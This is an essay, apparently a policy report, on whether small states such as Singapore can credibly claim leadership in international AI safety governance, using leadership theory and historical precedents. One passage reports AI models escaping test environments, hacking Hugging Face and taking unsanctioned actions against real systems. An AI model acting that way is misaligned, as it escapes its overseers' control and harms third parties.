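# Whether small states can credibly claim leadership in international AI safety governance

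## Small states, frontier AI and the bodies that try to govern it

A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Other governments cannot license or stop that work, but since 2023 many of them have joined an international effort to make AI safer by meeting at summits, testing models, drafting technical standards and sometimes negotiating law. Several of the most active participants are small countries, and some observers call this kind of activity leadership. Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, runs a national institute that tests AI models, brings safety researchers together once a year and chairs a forum of small countries at the United Nations. Switzerland, Norway, Finland, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Rwanda have also sought roles.

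### What makes a state small

Scholars mostly define small states by population. Thorhallsson (2018) reports in *Studying small states* that most studies in political science and economics set the limit at 10 or 15 million residents, though a few set it as low as one million. The Forum of Small States, an informal group at the UN, admits countries with fewer than 10 million people. It has 108 members, more than half of the UN, according to *Small States* by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

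The rival definition is based on a state's relationships with stronger states. Wivel, in *Maximizing Influence by Leading the Council*, calls a small state "the weaker part in an asymmetric relationship", which cannot by itself change how the relationship works. Thorhallsson gives the example of Denmark, which is the weaker party in its relationship with Germany but the stronger one in its relationship with Iceland. Germany's departure from the European Union would change the European order, while Denmark's would mainly affect Denmark. Long (2017), in *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship*, goes further, arguing that scholars should drop the category of small state altogether because any population threshold is arbitrary and influence in one field does not carry over to another. Mexico, with 113 million people by Long's count, is the weaker party in its relationship with the United States,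 but it makes little sense to call it small.

The two definitions classify several of the relevant states differently. The UAE had 11.29 million residents in 2024, according to official records cited by Gulf Labour Markets and Migration in *Total population residing in the UAE and demographic growth rates*, which puts it between the thresholds of 10 million and 15 million. It still belongs to the Forum of Small States, which considers a country's population only when it joins. Al-Ketbi (2026), in *The UAE Transforming into a Middle Power*, rejects population as a measure and points instead to the country's $569 billion economy, domestic arms industry and investment of about $110 billion in Africa. The UAE is surely the stronger party in much of Africa, but Al-Ketbi concedes that it has had limited influence over the outcomes of recent wars in its own region.

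Norway is the reverse case, a country of only 5.63 million people in early 2026 (Statistics Norway, *Population*) that owns the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, which holds roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Company boards have reason to listen to Norway, even if a minority shareholder cannot give them orders. Switzerland shows how little the 10 million population line means in itself. The country had 9,127,100 permanent residents at the end of 2025, 0.8 per cent more than a year earlier, as the Federal Statistical Office reported in *Population growth slowed slightly in 2025* (2026). At that pace it will pass 10 million in about twelve years, but crossing the line will not change its position relative to the EU or the United States.

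Singapore is small by the usual thresholds, with 6.21 million residents in June 2026, 3.68 million of them citizens, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore population rises 1.6% to 6.21 million*. Liow (2026), in *Threading the Needle*, puts the stock of American investment there at more than $467 billion, above the total for China, Japan and South Korea together, and notes that Singapore has been the largest foreign investor in China since 2013. Both powers would lose something if Singapore failed, but neither lets it set terms. Liow recalls a regional meeting in 2010 at which China's foreign minister, reportedly glaring at his Singaporean counterpart, remarked that "China is a big country and others are small countries". In November 2016, China impounded Singaporean military vehicles returning from exercises in Taiwan. In January 2017, the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership,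 a trade pact that Singapore had championed.

For AI governance, the useful definition combines the two ideas and treats a small state as one whose population and market are too small by themselves to change the behaviour of great powers or global firms. All four of these states fit this definition, though the UAE fits it least well.

In ordinary diplomatic usage, a middle power ranks between the great powers and the small ones. The term is in fashion, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, addressed a speech to the middle powers at Davos in January 2026 (*Canada's Carney urges middle powers to act boldly as global order fractures*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Writers on AI policy use it more narrowly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any jurisdiction that hosts no developer of the most advanced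 models but can influence how companies deploy them through its market, regional influence or regulation. Its twenty cases include Germany, Japan and India, but also Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE, so a state can be both small and an AI middle power. A developer shut out of Germany or Japan would lose noticeable revenue, whereas one shut out of Singapore would lose access to a market of only six million people. The UAE's advocates want it to be ranked as a middle power. Liow writes that Singapore's leaders have never sought that rank and that none of them "have entertained such visions of grandeur".

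### Frontier models and their dangers

A general-purpose AI model is trained on very large amounts of data and can perform many different tasks, from writing software to summarising medical records. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, or DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Legislators use a more exact measure, the amount of computation that goes into training. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" from 10<sup>25</sup>, a tenth as many. These thresholds only approximate the frontier, which moves every few months while the statutory numbers stay fixed, but they still distinguish countries by the models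 their companies train. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues note that, on outside estimates from July 2026, both fell short of California's threshold.

The developer's location matters because training determines what a model can do. Every product that another firm builds on the model inherits those abilities, including the dangerous ones. A government with no developer on its territory encounters the model only after others have made the main decisions.

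The "AI safety" that concerns governments here covers three kinds of danger. People may misuse a model, for example to develop a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Operators may lose control of a system, either because they cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut it down, or because it works around their oversight. A system may also cause harm by accident. Disputes over copyright, bias or jobs belong to AI policy more broadly.

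Until recently, loss of control was mostly studied in laboratory experiments and forecasts. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that models under test had broken out of their closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed an escape in August and Anthropic disclosed four cases in September. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people nineteen times in ten test runs. These cases fall somewhere between an accident and a loss of control. They were not misuse, because no hostile user had directed the models at these targets.

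Governments with jurisdiction over the companies used it. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the Los Angeles Times reported, and on 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, responded to the wider alarm with a proposal, writing in September that AI may in time need something like civil aviation's safety regime, which has thousands of standards and regulations for aircraft, airspace and airports.

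### Where international AI governance happens

A UN advisory body found in 2024 that governments, companies and international organisations had adopted hundreds of guides and principles for AI but had no common global framework, and that only a few states took part in most of the serious discussions. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that states still make the final decisions in these forums even where companies and researchers take part. This helps small states because it gives them a formal standing that far richer companies lack.

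The best-known forum is a series of summits. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. The signatories also included Singapore, Switzerland, Rwanda and the UAE. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted later summits, and Geneva will host the next in 2027. The declarations are not binding. The host has a good deal of freedom to choose the subject: Britain held an AI *Safety* Summit, France an AI *Action* Summit and India an AI *Impact* Summit.

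The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science grew out of the 2024 Seoul meeting and was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests models and studies their risks. The Network's founding members were the EU and nine countries, including Singapore and Kenya. They compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but they mostly cannot block a model's release. Almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues examined has the power to act on its findings.

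The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who summarise the research for governments once a year and do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all member states. Its first session is set for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Many countries are not invited to AI summits, and they can take part in international AI governance through these two bodies instead.

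Most of the law on frontier AI comes from Europe. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and, if the models pose systemic risk, to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Some critics doubt that the Commission will ever fully use these powers against American developers. Still, in the sample that Schwab and colleagues studied, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. As EU members, Finland and Estonia had votes on the Act, unlike Singapore and Switzerland.

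The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty is a framework convention, which sets out principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. Non-members may join, and eleven took part in the negotiations. None were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia, so neither Rwanda nor Singapore helped draft the text.

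Standards bodies do slower and more technical work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission share a committee on AI, which has produced standards including one for how an organisation should manage its AI systems. In Europe, two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. A standard is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it, and then it can matter a great deal. Each national body has one vote in an ISO ballot, so Singapore formally has the same say as China, but to influence a standard a country also needs engineers with time to take part in the drafting.

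### Why a small trading state wants a part

Liow traces Singapore's diplomatic activity to fear more than ambition. The country "must trade with all to survive", in a phrase Liow quotes, and great powers have little time for states that are not useful to them. AI is a new way of being useful. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, summarised the general policy as "We want to be useful but not made use of" in remarks printed in *S’pore must retain ability to say “no” to protect long-term national interests*, an article in the ruling party's magazine, Petir.

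Money is part of Singapore's motive. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (RSIS, 2025), by Pong Soon Wu, a doctoral student in Singapore, lists commitments of more than US$850 million from Google and a further S$12 billion from Amazon Web Services by 2028, in a city that already has over 70 data centres. Teo regards trust as core to a vibrant AI hub, and a reputation for careful rules helps attract investment. But some of the companies that Singapore courts build the models that most need watching, and a government that wants their data centres may be reluctant to offend them.

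Pong also connects the investment to security. The more deeply a small state embeds itself in the AI supply chain, the more a larger power stands to lose by coercing it. Small states have been coerced before, as when Estonia suffered a cyberattack in 2007 and Qatar's neighbours blockaded it in 2017. Access to the technology is a related worry, because nearly all of these states depend on foreign models. Pong quotes an AI developer in the region who asks, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" Singapore has so far responded with over S$1 billion of public money for its national AI strategy, which aims, among other things, to triple the number of AI specialists to 15,000.

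Small states also want a say in rules that they will have to live under whoever writes them. Singapore has worked towards this for decades, including in fields far from AI. It founded the Forum of Small States with Barbados and Cabo Verde in 1992 and has chaired it ever since. Its foreign ministry presents the forum as a way to give such countries "a bigger voice". In 2023, 55 of the forum's members formed a smaller group to push middle-ground positions in the talks on the UN's Pact for the Future. In September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda presented an *AI Playbook for Small States*, a collection of forum members' policies and practices, at the UN. allAfrica described it as a move "to help shape the global AI discourse".

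Others make stronger claims. Pong writes that "Singapore positions itself as an inclusive convenor and norm-setter in international AI policy" and plays "a key role in global AI governance" through initiatives such as AI Verify, its toolkit for testing AI systems. Pong also cites the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from the yearly scientists' meeting. The boldest claim comes from a business conference, where the programme note for Fortune's *Beyond Scale* (2025) held Singapore up as an example to other small states, which "can lead by shaping norms rather than dominating infrastructure", and asked whether neutrality could still bring influence as the United States and China drew apart. Teo, writing as a minister in the month when heads of the frontier companies were calling for a slowdown, promised less, saying that Singapore would test, learn and work with others, and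 that "We will not have all the answers from the onset."

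## What leadership means and what makes a claim to it credible

When Fortune's conference organisers said that Singapore leads by shaping norms, they implied that other countries act differently because of Singapore. Political scientists have been trying since the early 1990s to define what such a claim involves. Many of their cases come from environmental politics, where Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands long had a reputation for leading much larger countries.

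### Types of leadership

Oran Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, argued that leadership plays a large part in whether attempts to create international institutions succeed or fail. He distinguished structural, entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership.

A structural leader turns material power into bargaining leverage. Liefferink and Wurzel (2016), in *Environmental leaders and pioneers*, give the example of Germany, which in the 1980s used Europe's largest car market to win rules that brought in the catalytic converter, despite fierce initial opposition from France, Italy and Britain. A state can also have power because it causes a large part of the problem. China, for example, emits so much carbon dioxide that it has leverage in any climate negotiation. By the same logic, the United States and China have structural power over AI safety because their companies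 build the models that need to be made safe. A small state lacks both this power and the power that comes from a large market.

Entrepreneurial leadership depends on negotiating skill. The leader gets an issue onto the agenda and designs a package that offers every party something. Liefferink and Wurzel add that brokering does not count as leadership if it waters an agreement down. This condition is hard for the host of an AI summit to meet, because the host can usually collect more signatures by taking content out of the text.

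Intellectual leadership changes what negotiators believe their interests are. Young thought it was slow, because new ideas have to displace those officials already hold, and few people can develop a coherent system of thought during fast-moving talks. Liefferink and Wurzel call this cognitive leadership and include practical knowledge of how a policy works once companies have to follow it. A reliable test for dangerous abilities in AI models would be a contribution of this kind.

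Liefferink and Wurzel add a fourth type to Young's three, leadership by example, in which a country adopts a policy at home and others copy it. The country need not intend to set an example. Sweden designed its chemicals policy for domestic reasons, and the policy later became a model for the EU's.

Young was at least as interested in individuals as in countries, and wanted to "bring the individual back in" to the study of negotiations. The distinction matters when assigning credit. If a gifted chair rescues a negotiation, the chair's government will probably claim the success, but a country with a small diplomatic service may be unable to repeat it after that person retires.

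Structural leadership is closed to small states, so they have to rely on the entrepreneurial and intellectual types. Liefferink and Wurzel think they will usually need both, because expertise rarely persuades other governments without well-timed diplomacy. Small states have most influence early on, while governments are still working out what the problem is and want expert help. Denmark, for example, did a good deal to set the EU's environmental agenda but had little influence when the members voted. Most international work on frontier AI is still at this early stage, which favours small states for now. But expertise takes years to build, and a country needs it before the talks begin.

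### Leaders, pioneers and symbolic leaders

Liefferink and Wurzel distinguish leaders, which want followers, from pioneers, which go ahead for their own reasons and may not care whether anyone follows. They classify countries by how ambitious each country is at home and how much it asks of others. A country that is ambitious at home and asks a lot of others is a "pusher", which Wurzel, Liefferink and Torney (2018) later called a substantive leader in *Pioneers, leaders and followers in multilevel and polycentric climate governance*. A pioneer is ambitious only at home, a symbolic leader asks a lot of others but does little itself, and a laggard does little and asks little of others.

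The Netherlands was a symbolic leader when EU members divided up their joint target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Dutch negotiators skilfully promoted a complex compromise formula while their own government had conspicuously little ambition at home. Liefferink and Wurzel call this "cost-free leadership". The phrase sounds dismissive, but a symbolic leader can be useful, and the Dutch formula was a real contribution to the talks. However, other governments may stop listening once they notice what Liefferink and Wurzel call a credibility gap between a leader's rhetoric abroad and its policies at home.

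Sometimes others force a symbolic leader to close the gap between its promises and its actions. Germany made large climate promises, and EU institutions then expected it to keep them. International organisations can apply the same kind of pressure, but less strongly. Singapore and Switzerland are outside the EU, so the European Commission cannot hold them to their promises on AI.

Some substantive leaders act whether or not other states do. Others, which Liefferink and Wurzel call conditional pushers, take costly measures only if competitors take similar ones, because they fear losing business. A small trading state has obvious reasons to be a conditional pusher, and this is honest as long as it announces the condition.

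Hosting gives a country a platform, and it becomes leadership when the host achieves something there that another host would not have. The host of an AI summit influences the agenda by choosing the summit's subject, but the number of delegations that attend is not evidence of influence.

Acting early is easier to prove than leading, but it means less. A country that introduces the first carbon tax has led only if other countries follow its example, though it still counts as having led if they set higher taxes.

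A high place in an index is even weaker evidence of leadership. An index compares countries' attributes, such as their strategies, laws or computing capacity, so a country could rank first without any other government having changed anything because of it. Prizes have the same defect and can also serve as advertising. Wurzel and colleagues note that cities use the European Green Capital Award as a marketing tool.

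### How norms spread, and who gets the credit

Small states that cannot coerce anyone mostly hope to lead by changing norms. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describes how one can spread in three stages. First, norm entrepreneurs, working through some organisation, persuade a critical mass of states to adopt the new standard. Those states then press others to conform, and adoption speeds up in a "cascade". Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Many proposed norms never get past the first stage.

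A norm rarely reaches critical mass before a third of all states adopt it. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 to reach twenty countries, about a third of those that existed at the time, and some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted it first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later, so great powers do not have to start the process. The ban on anti-personnel landmines spread much faster. In May 1997, 60 states supported it, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 accepted the treaty that December.

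Finnemore and Sikkink also argue that some states are critical to a norm because its purpose would fail without them. For the landmine ban, these were the countries that made or used mines, and for frontier AI they are the countries where developers train the models. The one-third threshold is 65 of the UN's 193 members, so the 108 members of the Forum of Small States could pass it by themselves without including a single critical state. The landmine ban did spread without the United States, but every country that gave up its mines removed some danger. Countries without frontier developers can't reduce the danger from AI in the same way because they have no frontier models to give up.

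Ingebritsen's *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002) found that the Nordic countries, though militarily weak and economically dependent, deliberately promoted norms in environmental politics, conflict resolution and foreign aid. The article uses "social power" to mean this ability to offer other countries a different model of how to behave. *Scandinavia in World Politics* (2006), also by Ingebritsen, argued that the region had both the legitimacy and the domestic political attributes for an international role. Their success is encouraging for other small states only if those states have comparable attributes. The Nordic countries are rich democracies with long records as aid donors, so their experience is weak evidence of what Rwanda or the UAE could do.

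A small state can have selfish reasons for promoting a norm and still have a credible claim to leadership. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain most norm entrepreneurs without some altruism or belief in the cause, but they add that many act on a new understanding of their own interests. Singapore's wish to be useful to the great powers therefore does not disqualify it, though observers have reason to be careful because states benefit from a reputation for good works. *Moral authority and status in International Relations*, by Wohlforth, de Carvalho and colleagues, examines how small and middle powers seek status by being good states. The Nordic reputation for this is so well established that *Fantasy, Distinction, Shame*, a chapter on the subject, calls it a brand. *Internationalism and the Nordic countries*, a nordics.info article, reports that critics have accused Nordic governments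 of playing the world's conscience and inflating their foreign-policy agendas, but it also points to undoubted services such as the 2018 talks on Yemen in Stockholm.

Praise from abroad does not prove leadership either. Finnemore and Sikkink list praise, along with ridicule for states that deviate, among the means by which norm leaders get other states to conform, so a country that wins praise for its AI policy may simply be a good follower.

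### Costly signals

A government that means what it says and one that only wants the reputation will make the same speeches, so outsiders need another way to tell them apart. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study of credibility in international relations, describes the usual test, which is to look for an act so burdensome that an insincere actor would be unlikely to copy it.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a signal credible. The leader can sink costs by spending heavily at the outset, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their own hands with a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. In AI policy, a government sinks costs when it pays for a testing laboratory and ties its hands when it passes a law that courts can enforce against the government's own agencies, though a single act may do both.

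The logic is simple enough to put in numbers. Suppose that an act brings a state standing worth *R*, which covers respect, invitations and perhaps investment. A state performs the act if *R* is greater than the cost. The act therefore separates sincere from insincere states only under this condition:

cost to a sincere state < *R* < cost to an insincere state

All the figures in the table are invented.

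| Act | Standing gained (*R*) | Cost to a sincere state | Cost to an insincere state | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 10 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| Lavish summit | 10 | 9 | 9 | Both |
| Outside inspection | 10 | 6 | 14 | Only the sincere state |
| Outside inspection, with more prestige | 15 | 6 | 14 | Both |
| Outside inspection, with little prestige | 5 | 6 | 14 | Neither |

A summit that costs 2 leaves either type of state with a gain of 8, so both hold one. An observer who began by thinking that the host was as likely to be sincere as not has no reason to change that estimate. With outside inspection, the sincere state gains 4 and the insincere one would lose 4, so only the sincere state lets the inspectors in. Either state would lose 6 in staff time and secrecy, but the insincere state would lose another 8 because it would have to build the safeguards it has boasted about or be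 exposed.

Expense alone does not make a claim to leadership credible. The lavish summit costs a sincere state more than the inspection does, but it costs an insincere state just as much. An act cannot distinguish the two if it costs them the same and rewards them equally. Switzerland, for example, would spend the same amount on the 2027 Geneva summit whether or not it was sincere.

The last two rows show what happens when the prestige from inspection changes. When it rises to 15, even the insincere state gains 1 by accepting inspection, so as AI safety becomes more fashionable, acts that once proved a state's sincerity may stop doing so. When inspection brings little prestige, even the sincere state declines it unless it values inspection for its own sake. A small government that has taken no such demanding step may therefore be sincere but have found the burden too great.

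Governments do not divide neatly into sincere and insincere types, since the same government can have one ministry that courts data centres and another that worries about losing control of AI. Even a perfect signal shows only that a state means what it says, and a sincere state can still be mistaken or ignored.

### Six criteria

Six criteria cover most of the evidence that the theories require for a claim to leadership: following, cost, consistency, competence, independence, and effect on frontier developers.

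Leadership of any type requires *following*. Wurzel and colleagues set a high standard of proof, requiring that the follower adopted the same or a substantively similar approach because of the supposed leader. Good evidence would be a foreign law that copies the state's wording, or foreign officials who name the state as their model. It counts against the claim if those officials had already made up their minds, or if both governments were copying the EU. Attending a meeting or signing a declaration that changes nothing at home does not count as following. This criterion covers governments and the public or technical bodies that write rules, while the last criterion covers companies that build frontier models.

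*Cost* means the state has given up something that an insincere state would have kept. It might turn away an investor that refuses to have its models tested, or open its own AI systems to foreign inspectors. Money spent on events is weak evidence, particularly if the government expects to earn it back through investment and tourism.

A state meets the criterion of *consistency* if it does at home what it asks of others. The evidence is in its statutes, budgets and purchasing rules. The clearest sign of inconsistency is a government calling for international duties that it could impose on companies at home but chooses not to. Conditional pushers, which act only if others meet a condition, are harder to judge. Such a state is consistent if it names its condition in advance and acts once others have met it, but not if it keeps changing the condition.

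*Competence* is knowledge or skill that others lack and draw on. A testing institute shows it by finding faults that a developer missed, or by publishing methods that other institutes can reproduce and choose to adopt. An institute that only reruns developers' own tests shows very little competence. A diplomat shows it by finding a compromise that the parties had missed.

*Independence* is the ability to act against the wishes of a great power or company on which the state depends. If a government published an embarrassing test result about one of its largest investors, that would be strong evidence of independence. A long record of never displeasing a patron is weak evidence against it, since the state may have agreed with the patron. Neutrality does not prove independence, because a government that avoids taking positions has not shown what it would do under pressure.

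The hardest criterion for small states to meet will be *effect on frontier developers*, meaning that a company changes how it trains, tests, secures or releases a model and would not have done so without the small state. The influence can be indirect, for example through Brussels or Washington. A delayed release or an extra safeguard would count if documents or timing tied it to the state's action. A practice the company had already adopted would not count, and a joint press release is weak evidence. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that actors who recognise a norm feel obliged to justify breaking it, so such justifications can be a weaker sign of influence that appears before behaviour changes. The United States, for example, explained at length why it needed to keep landmines in South Korea. Similarly, a developer that explains to a small state why it skipped a test has accepted that it owes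 an explanation.

How much a state has to prove depends on how much it claims. If it claims to lead other small states, it needs followers among them but doesn't need to influence any AI developer. If it claims to help lead the effort to make frontier AI safe, it needs to have influenced developers, or at least to have a plausible way of doing so that has begun to work.

### Two imagined states

A state that hosts AI meetings competently deserves its guests' thanks, but it is providing a service rather than leading. Suppose a state has held four AI summits, chairs two UN committees and lends its conference centre to scientists every spring. Its guests sign declarations, but their rules at home do not change. The state has no followers and no effect on developers. An insincere host would have spent as much on the summits, so the spending is not evidence of sincerity. Nobody has tested the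 state's independence, and it is consistent only because it asks for nothing that it could fail to do itself.

Another hypothetical country has five million people and a law that forbids releasing any frontier model there without an outside evaluation. A company that breaks the law is fined a tenth of its turnover. No developer has an office in the country, and none has noticed the law. This state does better on consistency, since it has imposed on itself what it would like others to adopt. It also appears independent. But passing the law may have required no sacrifice. If no developer noticed it, no investor left because of it, and an insincere parliament could have passed it just as easily. The regulator's competence is also unknown, because it has never evaluated a model.

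A state whose AI safety law no other country has copied is at best a pioneer. It could become a leader without changing the law. If a large market copied it, as the EU drew on Sweden's chemicals policy, the state would have led by example. A state that hosts international meetings but asks nothing of its guests would have to start asking something of them before it could lead.

### The argument for small-state leadership

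Put as a formal argument, the case for leadership by a small state has three premises:

1. A state can lead the effort to make AI safe without having frontier developers at home.
2. Convening and technical standards make others follow.
3. The state's own conduct supports what it asks of others.

A state can credibly claim to lead if all three premises are true of it, though critics contest each one. The first holds only if some types of leadership do not depend on material power. The second is partly about a state's position in a network. Stacie Goddard, a political scientist at Wellesley College, argues that networks give resources to brokers, and a state that both American and Chinese officials are willing to visit may be a broker. If the second premise is false, the state is a pioneer or a host. If only the third is false, it is a symbolic leader.

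## Small states that led, or claimed to lead, in other fields

AI governance is too new to show whether a small state can lead when great powers control the technology, but efforts in other fields have had time to produce results. Since the 1950s, small states have started or chaired negotiations over weapons they did not own and seabed minerals they lacked the machinery to mine.

### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

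In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and France was close to having them. Ireland had no nuclear industry and belonged to no military alliance. On 19 September its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, told the UN General Assembly that countries could stop nuclear weapons from spreading before agreeing on disarmament. He later proposed a bargain in which the nuclear powers would not give the weapons to anyone else and other countries would not make them.

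The United States disliked the idea because it was planning to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. The Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war* describes declassified papers in which the State Department called the Irish resolution "potentially dangerous" and listed six reasons to oppose it. Aiken withdrew the draft, keeping only a vote on the paragraph that recognised the danger. He told the Irish parliament that 37 countries had voted for the paragraph, none had voted against it and 44 had abstained, according to the Oireachtas' *Nuclear Disarmament* (1959). The Soviet bloc voted for it and most Western countries abstained, so Ireland had support that autumn, but not from the countries it needed.

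Aiken brought his plan back to the Assembly every year. In the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll describes how critics in Ireland complained that "a tiny country" was making enemies of its friends, and how the deputy prime minister attacked the plan from inside the cabinet. The Assembly passed Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960, but the second asked only for temporary and voluntary restraint. The American position softened after John F. Kennedy succeeded Dwight Eisenhower as president in 1961.

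*Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), a confidential report by one of the Irish delegates, explains how the delegation won over both blocs that year. The delegates showed the draft in advance to the Americans, British, French, Soviets and several others. To please Moscow, they moved a reference to inspection from the operative text to the preamble. They declined to co-sponsor a Swedish resolution that also covered countries hosting an ally's weapons. The Swedish text passed in committee by 57 votes to 12, but the United States, Britain and France all voted against it. France would not vote for the Irish text either, but reluctantly agreed to keep quiet if the committee adopted it by acclamation. The committee did so, and the General Assembly also adopted it by acclamation on 4 December 1961.

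The matter then went to a committee in Geneva that the two superpowers co-chaired, and Ireland stepped back because its government thought the nuclear powers should settle the details. Fifty-five countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 1 July 1968, and it entered into force in 1970. Hunt, in *The Nuclear Club*, argues that American and Soviet leaders shared a compelling interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that Soviet officials particularly wanted to restrain Germany and marginalise China. James Cameron likewise sees Cold War arms control in general as a way for the superpowers to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

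More than thirty countries have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced that it was leaving. American alliances, sanctions and threats deserve much of the credit for the low number. The nuclear powers have been slower to keep their own promise to disarm. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that a conference to review the treaty ended in May 2026 without an agreed text for the third time running. The superpowers might well have reached such a treaty without Ireland, given how much they wanted one by 1968. But one of them opposed the idea in 1958, and Aiken's delegation kept it on the agenda until that superpower changed its position.

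### Singapore and the law of the sea

Another small state, Malta, set off the law of the sea negotiations. In 1967 its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, told the General Assembly that the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, should be the common heritage of mankind. The Assembly endorsed the principle in 1970 and called a conference, which ran from 1973 to 1982. Singapore's ambassador, Tommy Koh, became president of the conference in March 1981, after Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka died, and presided over the last two sessions, according to a United Nations commemorative volume (2003).

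Much of the work was done by the time Koh took over. Treves explains in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* that delegates worked by consensus and treated the text as a package, so a country could accept articles it disliked for the sake of others it wanted. Both superpowers wanted free passage for their navies, while many coastal states wanted fish and oil, so there was plenty to trade. Small groups handled the hardest points, and Jens Evensen, a Norwegian minister, led one of them. From 1975 the committee chairs wrote the drafts, which gave them considerable influence. The main question still open when Koh took over was seabed mining, on which the new Reagan administration had changed the American position.

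Private companies had already invested in seabed exploration, and the conference tried to win them over. A consortium that registered would get the exclusive right to explore its site and, once the convention was in force, an automatic right to a mining contract. Koh (1983) argued in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* that the production limits the Americans objected to would have "no bite" in practice. The United States also objected to the rules on technology transfer and compulsory settlement of disputes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 30 April 1982, after years of insisting on consensus, the United States asked for a vote and then voted against the convention, along with Israel, Turkey and Venezuela. The convention passed with 130 votes in favour and 17 abstentions.

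The industrial countries later got most of what they wanted. Talks under the UN Secretary-General produced an agreement in July 1994 that rewrote the seabed rules, and the convention came into force that November. *The U.S. Position on UNCLOS* holds that the changes met every American objection to those rules. President Clinton sent the convention and the agreement to the Senate in October 1994, but the Senate has never consented, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS)*. By 2008 the convention bound 154 states. It set the width of territorial waters at 12 nautical miles and gave coastal states economic rights out to 200. The United States treats most of its rules outside seabed mining as customary law.

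America's absence from the convention still matters for seabed mining. The convention's International Seabed Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, and more than 40 governments oppose mining in international waters for now, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The United States has begun its own licensing process anyway. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied for an American permit to mine in international waters and expected an answer by mid-December, as Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported in November.

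Young's point about individuals applies here, since the conference chose Koh personally and Singapore did not design the package. But another Singaporean diplomat, Rena Lee, presided over the talks that produced the High Seas Treaty in 2023. It protects marine life beyond national waters and came into force in January 2026. The United States has signed this treaty but not ratified it.

### Norway and cluster munitions

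Norway started the negotiations that led to a ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Those that don't explode at first can kill civilians years later. Governments had discussed the munitions in Geneva under a weapons convention that works by consensus, so any large producer could block a ban. When the talks stalled in November 2006, Norway invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. Forty-six backed the aim of a ban in Oslo in February 2007, and after rounds in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 adopted a treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008. It entered into force in August 2010.

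Norway could move this fast because it did not wait for the United States, Russia or China, none of which took part. Britain, France and Germany joined even though all three had cluster munitions, but Britain agreed only in the last days. The negotiators kept these countries in by letting members fight alongside allies that still use the weapons. Norway also destroyed its own stockpile, which counts in its favour on both cost and consistency.

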